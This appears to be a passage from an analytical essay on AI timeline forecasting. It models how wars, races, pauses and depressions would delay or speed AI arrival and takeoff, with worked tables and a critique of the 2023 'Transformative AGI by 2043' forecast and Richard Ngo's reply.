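A race that starts long before takeoff makes takeoff begin earlier. The race is also at full strength by then, so the whole takeoff goes m times as fast. But governments may well wait until AI is visibly transforming research, in which case the race is still building up during the first part of takeoff. The next table assumes a race doubles the speed, which is optimistic. At 1.5 times the speed, takeoffs still get shorter, but none of the five moves into or out of the fast or slow group.

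| Run | No shock | Race at full strength before takeoff | Race starts with takeoff, one-year build-up | War starts with takeoff, two-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 2.25 years |
| B | 1 year | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| C | 2 years | 1 year | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| D | 4 years | 2 years | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| E | 8 years | 4 years | 4.5 years | 6 years |
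| Fast share | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Slow share | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When the race starts with takeoff, the share of slow takeoffs falls to zero but the share of fast ones stays at 40%, however strong the mobilization eventually becomes. Progress continues at normal speed during the year-long build-up, so a takeoff that would have lasted more than a year is still unfinished when the extra resources arrive and can't become fast.

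If a war begins at the start of takeoff, the same break-even rule applies as before, with the duration of takeoff in place of R. If AI progress stops for two years and then resumes at double speed, only takeoffs that would otherwise have lasted more than four years get shorter. None of the takeoffs interrupted this way can be fast, because the stop alone lasts longer than a year.

Pooling could affect how long a takeoff lasts more than when it arrives. The AI Futures Project's rule is that ten times the chips gives five times the speed. By that rule, merging five laboratories into one with 3.5 times the chips would make an intelligence explosion about 2.4 times as fast, so a one-year explosion would take five months. If the merger were complete before takeoff began, run C's two-year takeoff would last ten months and count as fast. A government could therefore speed up a slow takeoff without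 building new data centers, though the estimate is uncertain and the waits for training runs and experiments would limit the gain.

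## Putting delaying and accelerating shocks into one forecast

Forecasters who include shocks usually include only those that delay AI. The clearest argument over whether this is fair concerns *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest and used its demanding definition, which required transformative AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They set the human cost at $25 an hour.

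### Ten chances multiplied together

The forecast is a product of ten chances. Each one assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
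| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The first five probabilities multiply to 1.1%, the baseline chance of arrival by 2043 if nothing goes badly wrong in the wider world. The last five multiply to 38%, so the paper gives a 62% chance that some disaster or government prevents arrival by 2043 in a world otherwise on course for it. Spread over the twenty years to 2043, this is 4.9% a year, almost the same rate as in the worked example. War alone accounts for 1.8% a year.

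The paper puts the chance of derailment at 62%, even though most wars and recessions end within a few years. Its reasoning is that a world on course for 2043 would probably get there only in the last five years before the deadline, so even a short delay would make it late.

We can check this argument with three-year stops that have a 5% chance of starting each year. If the runs that would meet a twenty-year deadline without stops all finish at random times in the last five years, stops push 44% of them past it, compared with 12% if they finish at random times over the whole twenty years. So the argument holds if AI would otherwise arrive shortly before the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this condition and suggest lower chances of derailment for anyone who expects AI sooner.

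### The forecast three years later

The deadline is still sixteen years away, but the estimates for the first few steps already look much too pessimistic. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028. Such AI would settle most of the questions about algorithms and learning, but not those about robots.

Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, many others expected slower progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, with AI experts somewhat closer. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind, but AI seems to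 have solved one in September 2026.

If the first three chances were 100%, the baseline would be 28%, and the derailments would lower it to 10%. Even these figures may be too low, because AI that good at research would presumably help with the robots and the chip factories too. The derailments would also matter more than in 2023, when they lowered the forecast from 1.1% to 0.4%, a difference few people would plan around.

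### Richard Ngo's reply

In the online discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the list of shocks ran in one direction. If a depression can knock AI off course, an extraordinary boom should be able to put it back on course by much the same mechanism. Ngo called such events "rerailments" and proposed three:

- an international race to build advanced AI, like the space race
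- an AI too expensive for general use but clever enough to supply the missing scientific breakthroughs
- massive economic growth that pours money into AI

Ngo gave each of the three a 5% chance of making a world meet the 2043 deadline when it would otherwise miss it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Since about 99% of worlds would otherwise miss the deadline, nearly all of this 14% is added to the forecast, which rises from 0.4% to 14%. If each chance were only 1%, the forecast would still rise to about 3%.

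Sanders replied that the paper, whose title gives a probability of less than 1%, hadn't assigned any probability to these events. He conceded that doing so was very reasonable and leads to much higher numbers.

Ngo also gave the best defense of the original forecast. If the chance of being on course is tiny, most of the worlds that are on course will be only just on course, and many of the others will miss by decades. It therefore takes a much smaller shock to push the first group off course than to bring the second group onto it. Ngo agreed that this follows from the paper's numbers, but pointed out that when 99% of worlds are off course, even a small chance of bringing them onto it changes the total a lot.

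Ngo also objected that if the technical steps are completed only just before 2043, hardly any time remains for a war to derail them. Sanders answered that the derailments come earlier. The 38% is the chance that a world that would have reached transformative AI by 2043 without disruption still does so once disruptions are included. This is the same as adding shocks to a baseline run, and the paper would have been easier to follow if it had described the derailment chances that way.

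Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also took part in the discussion, thought that disruptions and strange events slow technology down more often than they speed it up. But he added that they tend to raise very small probabilities, because they add uncertainty. Both claims can be true, and neither side worked out when one effect outweighs the other.

### The baseline at which shocks cancel out

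Write b for the baseline chance of arrival by the deadline, d for the chance that shocks derail a run that would have met it, and r for the chance that shocks rescue a run that would have missed it. Then:

chance with shocks = b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × r

Shocks leave the forecast unchanged if this equals b, which happens at

b = r / (r + d)

With a d of 0.62 and an r of 0.14, the break-even baseline is 19%. Shocks raise the chance of arrival by the deadline if the baseline is below 19% and lower it if the baseline is above 19%. If each rerailment has a 1% chance instead of 5%, the break-even baseline falls below 5%.

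| Baseline | With derailments only | With rerailments at 5% each | With rerailments at 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 14% | 3% |
| 10% | 4% | 17% | 6% |
| 19% | 7% | 19% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% | 26% | 20% |
| 90% | 34% | 35% | 34% |

The dispute therefore matters most to people who think AI is very unlikely by the deadline. Ngo's figures for the shocks lower the updated baseline from 28% to 21%, although the same shocks multiplied the 2023 forecast.

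The method in the third column is also seriously flawed, because it gives an answer between 14% and 38% whatever the baseline. It cuts a 90% forecast of AI by 2043 to 35%, even though someone that confident probably expects AI well before 2043. A two-year recession in 2030 could not make a run due in 2029 miss a 2043 deadline.

### Why a fixed chance is too crude

A fixed chance of derailment combines how likely a shock is with how likely it is to do enough damage to matter. The paper puts the risk of a severe depression at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and the chance that one derails AI at 5%. This implies that half of all severe depressions would push AI past 2043. Erich Grunewald, another participant in the discussion, guessed that one in ten would, because he found no sign that past financial crises had affected the growth of AI models. With the same 10% risk of a depression,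 his guess gives a 1% chance of derailment instead of 5%.

The share also depends on the run. A depression that costs two years of progress derails a run only if it would have finished within two years of the deadline. Drawing shocks along each run, as in the simulation loop, takes care of this without any extra assumptions. The worked example shows how much it matters for a deadline at year 12, when 80% of runs have arrived in the baseline:

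| Method | Chance of arrival by year 12 |
|---|---|
| One fixed chance of derailment for all runs, from 12 years at 5% a year | 44% |
| Each run is at risk only until it arrives, but any shock derails it | 62% |
| Each run is at risk only until it arrives, and each shock costs three years | 71% |

Using the fixed chance gives a loss of 36 percentage points instead of 9. About two thirds of the error comes from counting the risk of a shock over all twelve years for runs A, B and C, although they finish much sooner. More than half of the remaining error comes from run C, which would finish at year 6 and could have two three-year delays and still meet the deadline.

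Rerailments need the same treatment, which casts doubt on Ngo's numbers. Suppose a race begins in 2033 and doubles the speed of progress. By 2043 it completes twenty years of work, so runs that would have arrived between 2043 and 2053 arrive by 2043 instead. In the discussion, Sanders roughly guessed a 3% chance of arrival by 2053. On that guess, a race certain to happen would raise the forecast for 2043 from 0.4% to 3%, and a race with a 5% chance would raise it to only about 0.5%.

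Ngo's second event could have a much larger effect. An AI that made research ten times faster from 2033 would bring every run due in the following hundred years forward to 2043 or earlier, including all the runs that make up the paper's 41% chance of arrival by 2100. If each of the three events had a 5% chance and an effect that large, the forecast would be about 6%. So the paper left out something important, but 14% is too high unless one also rejects its view of how far away AI was. Many people now reject that view, but their forecasts are above the break-even baseline anyway.

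A war can both delay and accelerate AI development. Grunewald told Sanders there was perhaps a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AI by 2043 more likely, with a higher chance if the war came by about 2030 and almost none if it came in 2041. The break-even condition for a war gives the same pattern, since mobilization needs years to make up for the delay from the fighting. A war is better modeled as one event that first stops a run and then perhaps speeds it up, because separate chances of derailment and rerailment would allow a run to have the mobilization without the war.

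### Shock rates that rise with AI progress

The calculations so far mostly assume that the probability of a shock does not depend on AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead thought that a world on course for transformative AI would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics than the world in general, but less from natural pandemics.

Ngo thought the link with regulation ran the other way. Heavy regulation would slow down both algorithms and chips, so if both have advanced quickly, heavy regulation has probably not happened. Fast progress can provoke regulation and also be a sign that there hasn't been much so far. In a simulation, the modeler enters only the first effect, as a shock rate that rises with AI progress, and the second appears in the results automatically. With the steady rate of 5% in the worked example, 32% of all futures contain a shock, but only 13%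 of those in which AI arrives by year 12 do. People who estimate conditional chances by hand, as in the paper, have to account for both effects at once, which is difficult.

We have good reason to expect the risk of war to rise near takeoff. The Astral Codex Ten post *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares advanced AI with the first nuclear weapons. A country that learns its rival will have a decisive weapon next year can give in or risk attacking the program before then. The comparison is also partly reassuring, because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly.

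*AI 2027* is also the basis for exercises, run by its team, in which people play governments and AI companies starting from the scenario's spring of 2027. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war, although most reach superintelligence. The results are a reason to assume a higher rate of war near takeoff, but players may be more reckless than real leaders, so the rate can't be estimated from the games.

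Evidence on pauses is more recent. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause in the same post that moved their forecasts to 2027. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and also wants a pause. Such calls can fail, as the 2023 open letter did. But a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can help cause one, so the assumption becomes less likely to hold as more people believe the forecast.

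Suppose the shock rate in the worked example stays at 5% a year before takeoff and rises to 20% during it. Each stop still lasts three years. The last column of the table adds a one-in-five chance of a race that begins at year 1, builds up over two years and then keeps progress at 1.5 times its normal speed. A stop pauses the race along with all other progress, and both resume when the stop ends.

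| | No shocks | 5% a year throughout | 20% a year during takeoff | 20% during takeoff, and perhaps a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by year 2 | 20% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Arrival by year 6 | 60% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Arrival by year 12 | 80% | 71% | 66% | 68% |
| Arrival by year 24 | 100% | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Mean arrival | year 9.3 | year 10.7 | year 12.1 | year 11.5 |
| 90th percentile | year 24 | year 27 | year 30 | year 30 |
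| Fast takeoffs | 40% | 38.5% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Slow takeoffs | 20% | 23.7% | 32.7% | 32.0% |

The higher rate doubles the average delay of every run, since each spends a third of its time in takeoff. It also weakens the finding that early dates are safe from delay. Run A's chance of a shock rises from 7% to 14%, which doubles the reduction in its chance of arrival by year 2. But run A's takeoff lasts only six months, which still leaves little time for a war or a pause to begin. Shocks during takeoff would have to occur at a rate of about 130% a year, or one every nine months, to halve the chance of arrival by year 2.

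Takeoff duration changes more than the early dates do. Fast takeoffs were twice as common as slow ones in the baseline, but are now only slightly more common. This is mainly because Run D's four-year takeoff now has a 55% chance of being interrupted, up from 18%.

These results depend on when takeoff starts. Run A has a year at the lower shock rate before its half year at the higher one. Someone who thinks takeoff has already begun and will be over in a year should apply the higher rate to the whole year, which gives an 18% chance of a shock instead of 5%. A rising rate therefore matters more for the shortest current forecasts than it does in the example.

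The race doesn't change runs A and B, which finish before it reaches full strength. Overall, it makes the mean arrival date seven months earlier and adds two percentage points to the chance of arrival by year 12. Even if the race were certain, that chance would be 76%, below the 80% without shocks. The mean, however, would be slightly earlier than in the baseline.

The race and the stops are independent in this forecast, which is probably wrong. The same visible progress could lead governments to race or to agree on a pause, and a government that has chosen one is less likely to choose the other soon after. With separate events, some runs would contain a race and a pause at the same time. A modeler could avoid this by drawing a single "governments react" event and then choosing its direction at random.

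### What a published forecast should state

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published all ten numbers behind their 2023 forecast and invited readers to redo it with their own. Few forecasts allow this. Lifland and colleagues state that their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they give no rate for slowdowns or wars that a reader could use to remove that assumption.

The information needed would fit in a short table. For the last version of the worked example, it would look like this:

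| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline condition | No shocks in either direction |
| Milestones | Start and end of takeoff |
| Rate of delaying shocks | 5% a year before takeoff, 20% during it |
| Effect and length | All progress stops for 3 years, then resumes where it left off |
| Accelerating shocks | 20% chance of a race from year 1, with a two-year build-up to 1.5 times the speed |
| Links between them | Stops depend on each run's takeoff, and the race doesn't affect their rate |
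| Median arrival | Year 6 without shocks, year 6 with them |
| Arrival by year 12 | 80% without shocks, 68% with them |
| 90th percentile | Year 24 without shocks, year 30 with them |
| Fast and slow takeoffs | 40% and 20% without shocks, 34.5% and 32% with them |

The forecast should list each shock's rate and length separately. "A 30% chance that war derails AI" could mean frequent short wars or rare long ones, and readers with a different deadline can't use the number. Each rate also needs a range, since most of the rates are guesses.

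A forecaster who thinks accelerating shocks are negligible should add a line setting them to zero, so that readers can tell they were considered and not just left out. Readers couldn't tell this from the 0.4%.

The results without shocks are worth publishing even if the forecaster considers them unrealistic, because readers can then apply their own shock rates. For example, the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues gave is a 50% chance that AI surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028. For a reader who expects delaying shocks at a rate of 20% a year, the escape probability over the thirteen months that remain is 81%. Multiplying the two gives 40%, which is a lower bound however long the delays last.
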